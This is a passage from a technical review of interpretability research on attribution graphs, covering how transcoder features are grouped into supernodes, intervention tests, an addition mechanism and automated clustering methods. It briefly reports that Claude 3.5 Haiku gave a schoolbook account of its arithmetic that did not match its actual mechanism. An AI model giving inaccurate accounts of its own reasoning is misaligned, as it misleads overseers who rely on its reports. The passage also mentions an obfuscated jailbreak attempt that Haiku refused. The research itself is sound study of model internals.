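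Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by the vectors the features write and by their connections in the graph, but no method could produce the full range of groupings they needed. This may be because a clustering algorithm applies one measure of similarity throughout, whereas the researchers changed theirs from claim to claim. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a later approach that gives the feature descriptions to a language model, which forms the groups.

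Once the groups exist, a formula gives the strength of the arrow from supernode $S$ to supernode $T$:

$$A_{S\to T} = \frac{\sum_{t\in T} e_t \sum_{s\in S} A_{s\to t}}{\sum_{t\in T} e_t}$$

The inner sum adds up the edges from all members of $S$ to one member $t$ of $T$. The formula then averages over the members of $T$, weighting each by $e_t$, the fraction of its input that comes from outside $T$. A member that gets most of its input from other members of $T$ therefore gets little weight, and the arrow mainly reflects the features through which information enters the group.

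In the finished acronym diagram, the features for each of the three words activate a group that promotes that word's first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" or "say _A". These groups feed into "say DA_" and "say DAG", which promote the answer. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph treats as given.

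### Testing a group by reversing it

The graph describes the simplified copy, so its arrows are only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in one supernode to the negative of its value in the original model. They measure the total activation of each of the other supernodes, as a fraction of its usual value, and the change in the output. If an arrow leads from "Digital" to "say D_", reversing "Digital" should weaken "say D_". Setting features to zero often changes the output too little, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism, so they use negative values instead.

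The features write to several layers, which complicates the experiment. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the output of layer 2 may help cause the output of layer 3, so changing both could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with what they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what each MLP there should output with the changed features, and hold the MLPs to those outputs. MLPs after the range respond normally, but the attention patterns stay as they were.

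In the acronym example, reversing the features for each word weakened the features for its letter. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as the graph predicts. Reversing "say _A" barely changed the output until the reversal was five times as strong. One reason is that this supernode has only one member, while "say D_" has six. The size of an effect depends partly on how many features the researcher put in the group, so a weak effect doesn't show that a step is unimportant.

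The model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at a probability of 65%, and the prompt's graph has two parallel paths. On one path, the words "plays" and "sport" activate a "say a sport" group, which promotes basketball, football and other sports. On the other, Jordan's name activates features related to basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". Each path is a partial heuristic, like the rules for size and last digit in subtraction. If the paths are separate, interfering with one should make "basketball" less likely without much effect on the other path. Ameisen and colleagues found this pattern when they suppressed the "sport" and "Michael Jordan" groups separately.

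Some confirmations of this kind are automatic. If the target feature lies within the range of patched layers, the source's direct effect on it must match the graph, because the graph and the experiment perform the same calculation. In a chain from A to B to C to an output token, suppressing A will weaken B in any case, so the real test is whether C and the output also change as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the output, and they settle the groups and labels before measuring any effects.

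Their test on the Dallas prompt is more convincing than suppression alone, because the intervention had to produce a specific wrong answer. Haiku normally answers "Austin". They suppressed the "Texas" group and activated "California" features, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

A prediction can also fail. Haiku declines to say which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, and its graph for that question includes an "unknown name" group that promotes refusal. Activating this group in the question about Michael Jordan should have made Haiku refuse to answer that question too. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, this never happened, even when the researchers strengthened the activation until the model broke down. Such failures were uncommon in the paper's case studies, but the researchers chose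 those cases because the method had revealed something interesting in them.

### Where hand-made groups fall short

Reading a single graph and grouping its features can take a researcher more than an hour. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had not scaled the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens.

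The labels can make the groups seem tidier than they are. The "Michael Jordan" supernode includes features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features, one of which responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues include such features if they share something relevant to the prompt. They do not measure how coherent their groups are, and leave readers to judge this by inspecting the features.

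They also usually tried several layer ranges for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a group can affect the output at all, but it makes the effects look larger than a range fixed in advance would. It also tests the graph only coarsely, since the graph in principle predicts the effect of every feature at every layer.

Other problems come from the graph itself, so better grouping wouldn't solve them. Asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku correctly picks B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affects the answer through the attention patterns. In another case, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals,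 and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what triggered the refusal.

It is also hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism. Since no feature was active on all twelve "during" prompts, a "say during" supernode would need different members on different prompts. Two graphs can have identical labels but few features in common, and the mechanism may be the same even when the features differ.

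### Replications on open models

Anthropic has not published the weights of Haiku or of the 18-layer model, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments exactly. Anthropic did release software for building the graphs on models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe this software in *circuit-tracer* (2025) and use it to repeat two of the Haiku experiments on Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model from Google.

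Hanna and colleagues grouped the features for the Dallas prompt by hand and again found a "Texas" supernode. They multiplied the activations of its features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their values on the Oakland prompt. This changed the most likely answer from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%, and lowered "Austin" to 9%. In the second experiment, they used the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", the start of a Spanish sentence about which sport he plays, and found separate groups for basketball and for Spanish. When they multiplied the activations of the Spanish features by −2, the model continued the sentence in English but still wrote about basketball.

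These results show that the method also works on models other than Anthropic's, though two of the four researchers had worked on the original studies. The strong interventions suggest that the groups contain only part of what the model uses to represent a state or a language.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a more independent check. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wrote its own version of the method and applied it to GPT-2 Small with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Goodfire could compare its features with a known mechanism, because Hanna, Liu and Variengien had used other means in 2023 to find MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

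The match was partial. Goodfire took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers, then measured which years these features promote for about a hundred starting years. Some of the most influential features were typically active just before the larger numbers in a sequence, and they promoted late years. However, two of them promoted nearly the same years regardless of the starting year, so one could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. The neurons from 2023 adjust to the starting year, so these features are a cruder version of the known mechanism. Goodfire also didn't form supernodes, so this tested the graph and its features but not grouping by hand.

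Another feature had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted answers from about 10 to 30. It applies to a war that began in 1711 but would have no effect for one that began in 1750. If other features cover other ranges, a "greater than" supernode made from this graph would contain only the ones that apply near 1711. In a five-organization review of the replications, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen call attribution graphs "execution traces" for this reason. A graph records how a model handled one input, and researchers can see a general algorithm only by comparing many related prompts.

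## How grouping turned a list of heuristics into pathways: 36 + 59

Nikankin and colleagues did not trace how neurons affect one another, but an attribution graph records such effects between features. Ameisen and colleagues used one to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". After grouping the features, they found one pathway for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. (They added "calc:" because their 18-layer research model does much better with it. On such sums Haiku is always right, and the smaller model is right 98.6% of the time.)

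### Three classes of feature

There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could run all of them and draw a complete operand plot for every feature active on the equals sign. They also plotted how strongly each feature directly promotes each possible answer, then sorted the features by hand. The influential ones fell mostly into three classes.

| Class | Active when | Shape on the operand plot | Last-digit example | Rough-size example |
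|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operand | One number meets a condition | Horizontal or vertical stripes | Adding a number that ends in 9 | Adding a number near 57 |
| Lookup-table | Each number meets its own condition | Points or patches, often repeated in a grid | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | A number near 36 plus one near 60 |
| Sum | The sum meets a condition | Diagonals | Sum ends in 5 | Sum is near 92 |

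A condition can be precise, picking out a single number or last digit, or fuzzy, covering a range 2 to 50 wide. Some conditions depend on the number itself, and others only on its remainder after division by 10 (the last digit) or 100 (the last two digits), or less often by 2, 5, 25 or 50. A few features respond to a written pattern, such as "starts with 51", but they have little influence on these sums.

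The operand and sum features match the heuristics about operands and results that Nikankin and colleagues had found in neurons. The lookup-table features were new, and they connect the operand features with the sum features.

### From 36 and 59 to 95

The last-digit path begins with features that respond to a 6 at the end of "36" and a 9 at the end of "59". At the equals sign, the 9 feature activates an operand feature for adding a number that ends in 9. That feature and the 6 feature activate the lookup-table feature for 6 + 9, which activates "sum ends in 5".

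Other features respond to the approximate size of each number. In one path, the feature "adding a number near 57" feeds the lookup-table feature for a number near 36 plus one near 60, which activates "sum is near 92". A parallel, less precise path goes through a lookup-table feature for a number near 40 plus one near 50.

The paths meet at a feature for sums that end in 95, and together they promote the answer 95. The size estimate can be slightly wrong without causing an error. An estimate of 92 selects 95 because 95 is the closest number that ends in 5, and any other estimate less than 5 away from the true sum would do the same.

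No feature in this account carries a 1. The size paths don't need to, because they estimate the sum of the whole numbers, not of their tens digits. This would fit what Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama, where the neurons for the ones digit don't handle most of the carry, although the two studies used different models and different units of analysis. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same operand, lookup-table and sum features as before, so Haiku's explanation was a misleading guide to the mechanism.

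Many features along the paths also affect the answer directly. The lookup-table feature for 6 + 9 promotes all answers that end in 5, and the rough-size features promote answers in their range. Each is itself a heuristic, and almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call the mechanism a "Graph of Heuristics", in contrast to the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described.

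### Why there is a lookup step

A feature cannot go directly from the two operands to "the sum is 5". To see why, suppose that attention brings information about each number to the equals sign separately, so that a feature's input has one term for each number:

$$p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

Here $u(a)$ is the contribution of the first number, $v(b)$ is the contribution of the second, and $c$ is a constant. The feature is active when $p$ is positive. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so $p(1,4)$ and $p(2,3)$ are both positive, and so is their total:

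$$u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c > 0$$

The same terms can be paired differently, as $u(1)$ with $v(3)$ and $u(2)$ with $v(4)$:

$$p(1,3) + p(2,4) > 0$$

If two numbers have a positive total, at least one of them must be positive. The feature must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although those sums are 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

The constraint applies to rough sizes too. A feature that is active for 92 + 0 and for 0 + 92 must also be active for 0 + 0 or 92 + 92, so no feature can detect a sum near 92 in one step. A feature could detect a sum above 92, which the constraint allows.

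Intermediate lookup-table features solve the problem. The feature for 6 + 9, for example, only has to detect that two conditions hold together. If each condition contributes 1 and $c$ is −1.5, the feature is active when both hold and inactive when only one does. A later feature can then represent "sum ends in 5" by responding to any of the lookup-table features for 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

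The proof covers transcoder features and simple neurons, which apply a threshold to a weighted sum. It does not cover gated neurons, which most modern language models use, as Arora and colleagues note. A gated neuron passes one weighted sum through a function that preserves its sign, then multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. If the sums are $a+b-4.5$ and $5.5-a-b$, and $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, the activation is positive only when $a+b=5$. A gated neuron could therefore do in one step what takes a transcoder two. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the lookup-table features to the architecture of both the model and the transcoder, but if Haiku's neurons are gated, the constraint alone does not establish that Haiku needs the lookup-table step.

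### Suppressing one path at a time

To test this account on Haiku itself, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one supernode at a time, again with negative activations. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the whole last-digit path and left "sum is near 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number weakened "sum is near 92" and left the last-digit path mostly intact, so the two kinds of path are largely separate.

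The answers themselves are harder to interpret. With the "ends in 6" features suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was 8, as if Haiku had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91.

In both results the last digit changed and the tens digit stayed the same, which fits the claim that the last digit has its own path. The second result counts against the idea that the remaining digit is used twice. One success in two attempts is weak evidence for that idea anyway, because there would be a 21% chance of at least one match if all nine wrong last digits were equally likely. Ameisen and colleagues also warn against reading much into the 98. The graph predicts which path an intervention will damage, but not which wrong digit will come out. One likely reason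 is that negative activations put the model in a state it never normally reaches, where features outside the diagram may decide the answer.

Suppressing the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 spread Haiku's prediction over about five numbers, as expected if the sum's approximate size were still available but its last digit were not. Suppressing "sum ends in 95" spread the prediction more widely.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the lookup step more directly in an experiment. They had noticed that the feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so Haiku has to add 36 to 59 to predict that volume 36 appeared in 1995. In a table of astronomical measurements, the same feature is active where a period of 38 or 39 minutes begins at minute 6 and should end at minute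 45.

In the *Polymer* citation, the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, and Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This result is better evidence than the 98 in the earlier experiment, because we can work out in advance from the new features' label which last digit should appear. It also shows that Haiku uses the lookup step in prompts that aren't written as sums.

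The result of a lookup can be an intermediate step rather than the final answer. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, and they also feed into later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features respond to the type of expression and help select this second use.

### From one sum to every two-digit sum

To find connections that hold on all prompts and not just one, Ameisen and colleagues calculated the virtual weight from a source feature $s$ to a later target feature $t$:

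$$V_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

This is the formula for an edge in an attribution graph, but it omits the activation of $s$ and the routes through attention heads, so the result is the same for every prompt. Leaving out attention loses some connections, but most of the computation for these sums happens at the equals sign, after attention has moved the operands there.

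Interference makes most virtual weights misleading. The features' directions overlap, so nearly every pair has some weight between them. If two features are never active together, a large positive weight between them has no effect on what the model does. In the 18-layer model, a feature that promotes names of games has some of its largest weights to features for peptides, car design and oil refinement. Filtering by size doesn't solve the problem, because in a sample of 1,000 features, many of the largest positive weights connected pairs that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

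One remedy is to scale each weight by how active the two features are together:

$$V'_{s\to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many texts. This brings billiards, sudoku and blackjack to the top of the list for the games feature. But it can make a tiny weight look important, and it hides suppression, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active when the other is active.

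For addition, Ameisen and colleagues used a simpler remedy and kept only the features active on addition prompts. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, or about 4.3 million possible pairs. The whole graph is still too large to read at once, but most of its connections make sense when compared with the operand plots, and a reader can explore them one feature at a time.

The corresponding graph for Haiku shows that the path for 36 + 59 is part of a general pattern. The operand feature for adding a number that ends in 9 also feeds into lookup-table features for 0 + 9 and 9 + 9. The "sum ends in 5" feature receives input from the features for 4 + 1 and 8 + 7 as well as 6 + 9. The feature for 6 + 9 also feeds into features for sums that end in 15, 25 and so on, which probably become active when the approximate size of the sum also matches.

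The graph still describes the transcoder, and another transcoder might contain different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders more than once on the same layer. Of the million features in one transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second training run, and about half of those corresponded to single neurons. These figures come from transcoders for single layers of open models and may not carry over to Haiku, but they are a reason to look for the same structure in units that don't depend on a transcoder.

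Arora and colleagues did this with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron and each last digit, they calculated how well the neuron's contribution to the answer separates sums with that digit from other sums. For every digit, they found neurons that do this well. As a control, they tried remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9, which have no special role in decimal addition, and found no such neurons. They also found neurons for the tens digit, but the patterns were noisier and may reflect the approximate size of the sum. Their search covered properties of the sum, so the results support the end points of the two kinds of path but do not test the lookup step.

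### The mistakes that complete plots exposed

Researchers usually label a feature by reading texts in which it is active. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled the addition features this way, but the operand plots showed that many of the labels were wrong. They had labelled one feature "sum ends in 5" because a number ending in 5 tended to follow it in the texts. Its plot showed that it was the lookup-table feature for 6 + 9, which is inactive for 7 + 8. They had also confused rough-size features of different widths. Some features that seemed to respond to only a few numbers may have looked that way because those numbers are common in the texts.

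Automatic labels can be even less accurate. One neuron that Arora and colleagues found separates sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its label, generated from text examples, describes it as responding to the word "and" before lists. Another neuron favours sums that end in 7, and its label mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents. These years end in 7, which is a clue to the neuron's role in addition, but a reader would have to know already what to look for.

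Mistakes like these affect the grouping as well as the labels. Someone who took the feature for 6 + 9 to be a sum feature would probably put it in the same supernode as "sum ends in 5", and the lookup step would disappear from the diagram. For sums, the mistake is visible in the operand plot, but there is no such plot for a feature that is active on harmful requests or unfamiliar names. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" each cover features with different roles at different depths. If so, some supernodes in their other case studies may combine an intermediate step with its result.

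## Grouping features into supernodes automatically

Grouping features by hand is slow, so three research teams have tried to automate it. One method compares neurons by what drives them and what they affect, another compares how features respond to specially written prompts, and the third gives written descriptions of the features to a language model. All three find a "Texas" group, or something close to it, in graphs for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Only two of the methods have been tried so far on addition, where researchers have a known mechanism to compare against, and both did less well there.

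### Comparing what drives a neuron and what it drives

Units are usually labeled using the texts that activate them most and the tokens they promote. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that this evidence is too local, because a neuron can depend on words much earlier in a text and affect predictions much later. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In the lowest layer, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token position more than half the time.

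ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile for each prompt. The profile has an input list, with one number for each token of the prompt, and an output list, with one number for each of the most likely answers:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{output}_j = h\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial h}$$

Here $h$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th token, and $z_j$ is the logit of the $j$-th answer. The derivatives come from a simplified, locally linear version of the model, similar to the one used to build a feature-based attribution graph. The input list estimates how much of the activation comes from each token, and the output list estimates how much the neuron adds to each answer's logit.

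To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists, $p$, and of their output lists, $q$. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists with the same proportions, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for exact opposites. The two values are then combined as

$$s = \frac{2\,p^{+}q^{+}}{p^{+}+q^{+}}$$

where $p^{+}$ equals $p$ if $p$ is positive and zero otherwise, and $q^{+}$ works the same way. This is a harmonic mean, which is high only when both values are high. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.6, then $s$ is 1.08 / 1.5, or 0.72. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is −0.8, the same words drive both neurons but one mostly promotes the answers that the other suppresses, and $s$ is 0. A plain mean would give 0.05 for that pair. With a $q$ of −0.3 it would give 0.3, a substantial link between neurons that tend to work against each other.

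The final similarity of two neurons is the average of $s$ over the prompts whose graphs contain both of them. These similarities form a matrix $A$, which describes a network with links of different strengths. ADAG divides the network by spectral clustering, which starts from another matrix:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's total link strength. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues tend to give similar values to strongly linked neurons. ADAG uses $k$ of these eigenvectors to give each neuron $k$ coordinates, then uses the k-means algorithm to group neurons with similar coordinates into $k$ clusters. The researchers chose $k$ by hand, using 64 clusters for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition.

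Arora and colleagues compared several clustering methods on the questions about capitals. The silhouette score measures how much more similar neurons are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the clusters overlap. An opposing pair is two neurons in the same cluster that affect every candidate answer in opposite directions. Size variation is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. Each cell gives the result for 16 clusters, then for 64.

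| Method | Silhouette | Opposing pairs | Size variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.34 / 0.39 |
| ADAG without the scaling by $D$ | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% | 1.91 / 3.05 |
| Plain mean, negative values set to zero, no scaling by $D$ | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% | 1.79 / 2.04 |
| k-means on the profiles themselves | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% | 2.97 / 4.16 |

ADAG nearly eliminates opposing pairs and keeps the clusters similar in size. Without the scaling, the harmonic mean alone leaves 11.7% of pairs opposing, probably because a few very large clusters absorb neurons that have little in common.

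However, a silhouette of 0.07 to 0.19 is low. Many neurons would fit a neighbouring cluster about as well as their own, so the exact cluster boundaries do not mean much. All three measures also use the profiles or the clusters themselves, so they cannot show whether a cluster has a distinct effect on the model's answers.

### What happens when a cluster is missing

Arora and colleagues tested this by setting all the neurons in one cluster to zero and looking at the answer. Llama normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin" at 96.5% probability. Without the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" at 93.4%, as if it had identified the state but not the capital. They removed 25 clusters one at a time on this prompt, and only three of these removals brought "Austin" below 94%.

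Llama tends to answer one question about a city in Georgia with "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta". Removing a cluster labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the most likely answer, as expected from the label.

To label each cluster, one language model proposes descriptions of the inputs and outputs, and another predicts the cluster's scores from each description. ADAG keeps the descriptions whose predictions correlate best with the real scores. Arora and colleagues compared this procedure with a human expert on eight groups made by hand. The language model's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while the expert's had 0.78 and 0.65. The comparison favors the language model, because its figures are for the best of 20 attempts as judged by the same scoring procedure.

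Another model shortens the descriptions to labels of one to three words, which can make a poor description look clean. The input description behind the label "North Carolina" begins with the meaningless string "mustacheardownloader". Another cluster appears in the paper as both "Los Angeles California" and "state tokens", which suggest different roles. When Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, a larger model, removing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. The researchers describe this cluster as a broad one for capitals, but a reader would not have predicted the result from the label alone.

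They also used ADAG to find clusters that influence whether Llama gives harmful medical advice.

For addition, they ran ADAG on 10,000 sums and examined 18 + 24 in detail. Heat maps show when each cluster contributes to the answer. The cluster "correct even operand sums" is active when the sum is even, and "sums near 42" is active when the sum is near 40 or, despite its label, near 140. These patterns resemble the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found, and ADAG found them without being given a list of candidate rules.

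But neither removing a cluster nor doubling its activations ever changed the answer from 42. Removing "correct even operand sums" had a small effect of the expected kind, raising the odd neighbours 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%. Removing "sums near 42" made almost no difference. This is unsurprising when many heuristics support the same answer, as with the six neurons behind "an", but it leaves most of the labels for addition unconfirmed. Removing several clusters together, or exchanging one for another to produce a particular wrong answer, would test the labels better.

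### Sorting features by their responses to probe prompts

A feature that is most active on the word "is" might detect that word or promote whatever should come after it, and one prompt is not enough to tell which. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) therefore records how each feature responds to several related prompts. The paper uses Gemma-2 2B with a public cross-layer transcoder. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probes about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

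One feature from layer 20 peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt. In the probes it also responds to "the" and "as", and its strongest response is to "the" just before "capital city". Birardi and Paulo conclude that it promotes the word "capital".

Fixed rules assign each feature a role. The program tries them in this order and stops at the first one that fits:

| Role | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | The feature peaks on the same token in at least 80% of the probes and has no other peak token |
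| Say X | The strongest response to a function word, such as "is" or "the", exceeds the strongest response to a content word by at least half of the feature's maximum; the feature peaks on function words with a confidence of at least 0.9; and it is in layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | The activity is spread over the prompt, so that (peak − mean) / peak has a median below 0.45 |
| Concept | The feature is in layer 3 or earlier, or peaks on content words at least half of the time, or falls short of the required difference for "Say X" |

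A feature with a peak of 10 and a mean of 6 scores 0.4 on the third rule and counts as a relationship feature if it fits neither of the first two rules. With a mean of 1, it would score 0.9 and go on to the last rule. That rule is loose enough to accept nearly every remaining feature, and the program sets aside the few that don't fit.

The program then names each dictionary or concept feature after the content word that activates it most. It names each "Say X" feature after the nearest content word within seven tokens, using a list of function words to determine the search direction. For example, it searches forward from "is". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

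This method lets a researcher trace every assignment back to a threshold and correct it. But the rules still contain many human choices, since Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on pilot examples and wrote the list of 87 function words for English. The method produced incoherent results on a French prompt until they added French words. Small changes to the thresholds have little effect, as moving any of the main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features.

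The four roles don't capture all the differences in the data, though. When Birardi and Paulo applied ordinary clustering algorithms to the measurements for about 8,000 features, the best clusterings had between 8 and 13 types. The dictionary role seems to combine two kinds of feature.

For the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, including "Texas", "capital" and "Say (Austin)". Birardi and Paulo report a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53 for the result. A graph annotated by hand scored 0.70 and 0.30. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from grouped features, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Replacement is the share of the influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes through grouped features.

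These scores don't measure how good the groups are. They depend only on which features are in some group, so shuffling the 458 features among the eight supernodes would leave both scores unchanged. The human graph also contained only 21 features, which makes lower scores almost inevitable.

### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo's main experiment depends on the groups. They tried to change the model's answer from one state's capital to another's by suppressing features from the source state's groups and amplifying features from the target state's groups. They then checked whether the target's capital appeared in the model's output. They ran the same test on books and their authors, companies and their founders, and painters and their first names.

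The labelled groups were compared with two controls. The first was a random set of features from outside the groups, with as many features in each layer as the groups had. The second was made up of the most influential features, regardless of label, added until their total influence matched that of the labelled features.

| Task | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
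| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups did best in every task, although for painters the difference from the most influential features was too small to rule out chance. (That control covered only 56 of the 90 painter swaps.)

The headline percentages are best-case results. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo counted the best result from seven combinations of groups, such as state and capital without city, and tuned the strength of the intervention. The random control had three draws and the same tuning. With all the groups included and one standard strength, only 31.4% of swaps between states and 6.7% of swaps between authors succeeded, compared with 4.6% and 0% for random features.

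Another comparison shows that extra attempts cannot explain the whole difference. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answers for the other 49 states to "Austin", using either their own automatic Dallas groups or the ones made by hand. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the handmade ones for 38. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels on the handmade groups and again tried all seven combinations, they did not succeed for any state.

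Each attempt amplified an average of only four features with the human groups, compared with about 97 with the automatic groups. Most of the features the automatic method adds to a group therefore seem unnecessary for this purpose. However, the comparison covers only half of each swap, because the features to suppress always came from automatic groups.

Random features removed the original answer surprisingly often. In the book task they did so in 88% of cases, compared with 64% for the labelled groups, and they also removed it more often for founders and painters. So when an answer disappears, that is only weak evidence that a group has the role its label describes. The same caution applies to removing clusters in ADAG, but most clusters there had little effect on "Austin", so the few large effects are some evidence of those clusters' roles.

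A failed swap can also show that a group of features has a misleading name. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model name the founder of Oculus instead of the founder of the company that makes Windows. When they amplified the groups for Oculus, the model gave a probability of about 55% to "Rift", an Oculus product. The groups seem to have represented the product more than the company.

### Letting a language model group the descriptions

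The method in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* groups features with a language model instead of attribution profiles or probes. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then makes three passes, proposing groups for the 50 most influential features, assigning the remaining features in batches, and finally merging, renaming or dropping groups. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

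The instructions include many of the judgements researchers make when they group features by hand. The model must keep features for a concept apart from features that promote the word for it, and discard most patterns that concern only grammar. It must also judge relevance by the prompt. For the Dallas question, it may merge features for the surrounding southern states but should keep those for Texas separate. It decides how many groups to make and can leave a feature ungrouped.

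The researchers used two readability scores to compare the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for Gemma-2 2B. For each group, a language model first describes the whole group. In the description test, a language model has to pick the only one of ten feature descriptions that belongs to the group. In the text test, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate members of the group.

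| Groups | Description test (chance 10%) | Text test (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups do much better on the description test, but the test favours them. GPT-5 mini forms its groups from the same descriptions that appear in the test, while human annotators can also use the graph. The test also takes its wrong options from features that belong to no group. After GPT-5 mini sorts every feature, the only ones left ungrouped are those it considered irrelevant, which are easy to rule out. A person may group only some of the Texas features, and the rest can then appear as wrong options. On the text test, where the descriptions matter less, people and the language model did about equally well.

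A more informative test used 100 questions about capitals, such as "The capital of the country containing Toronto is". The model is supposed to identify the intermediate state or country first, so each question's graph should contain a group for it. The method found one in 97 graphs. In two others, people found suitable features that the method had left ungrouped, and the remaining graph had no suitable features. Doubling the activations in these groups raised the probability of the correct answer, and setting them to zero lowered it.

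The researchers repeated the grouping with raw neurons in place of transcoder features. GPT-5 mini placed 60.2% of the transcoder features in a group but only 21.6% of the neurons. For a question about Burlington, it formed a "Vermont" group from the features but not from the neurons. One would expect this if many neurons are polysemantic. However, the percentages exaggerate the difference, because the neuron graphs had about 148 units each and the feature graphs about 45, so the neuron graphs included more units of minor importance. GPT-5 mini grouped similar numbers of each, 32 neurons and 27 features per graph.

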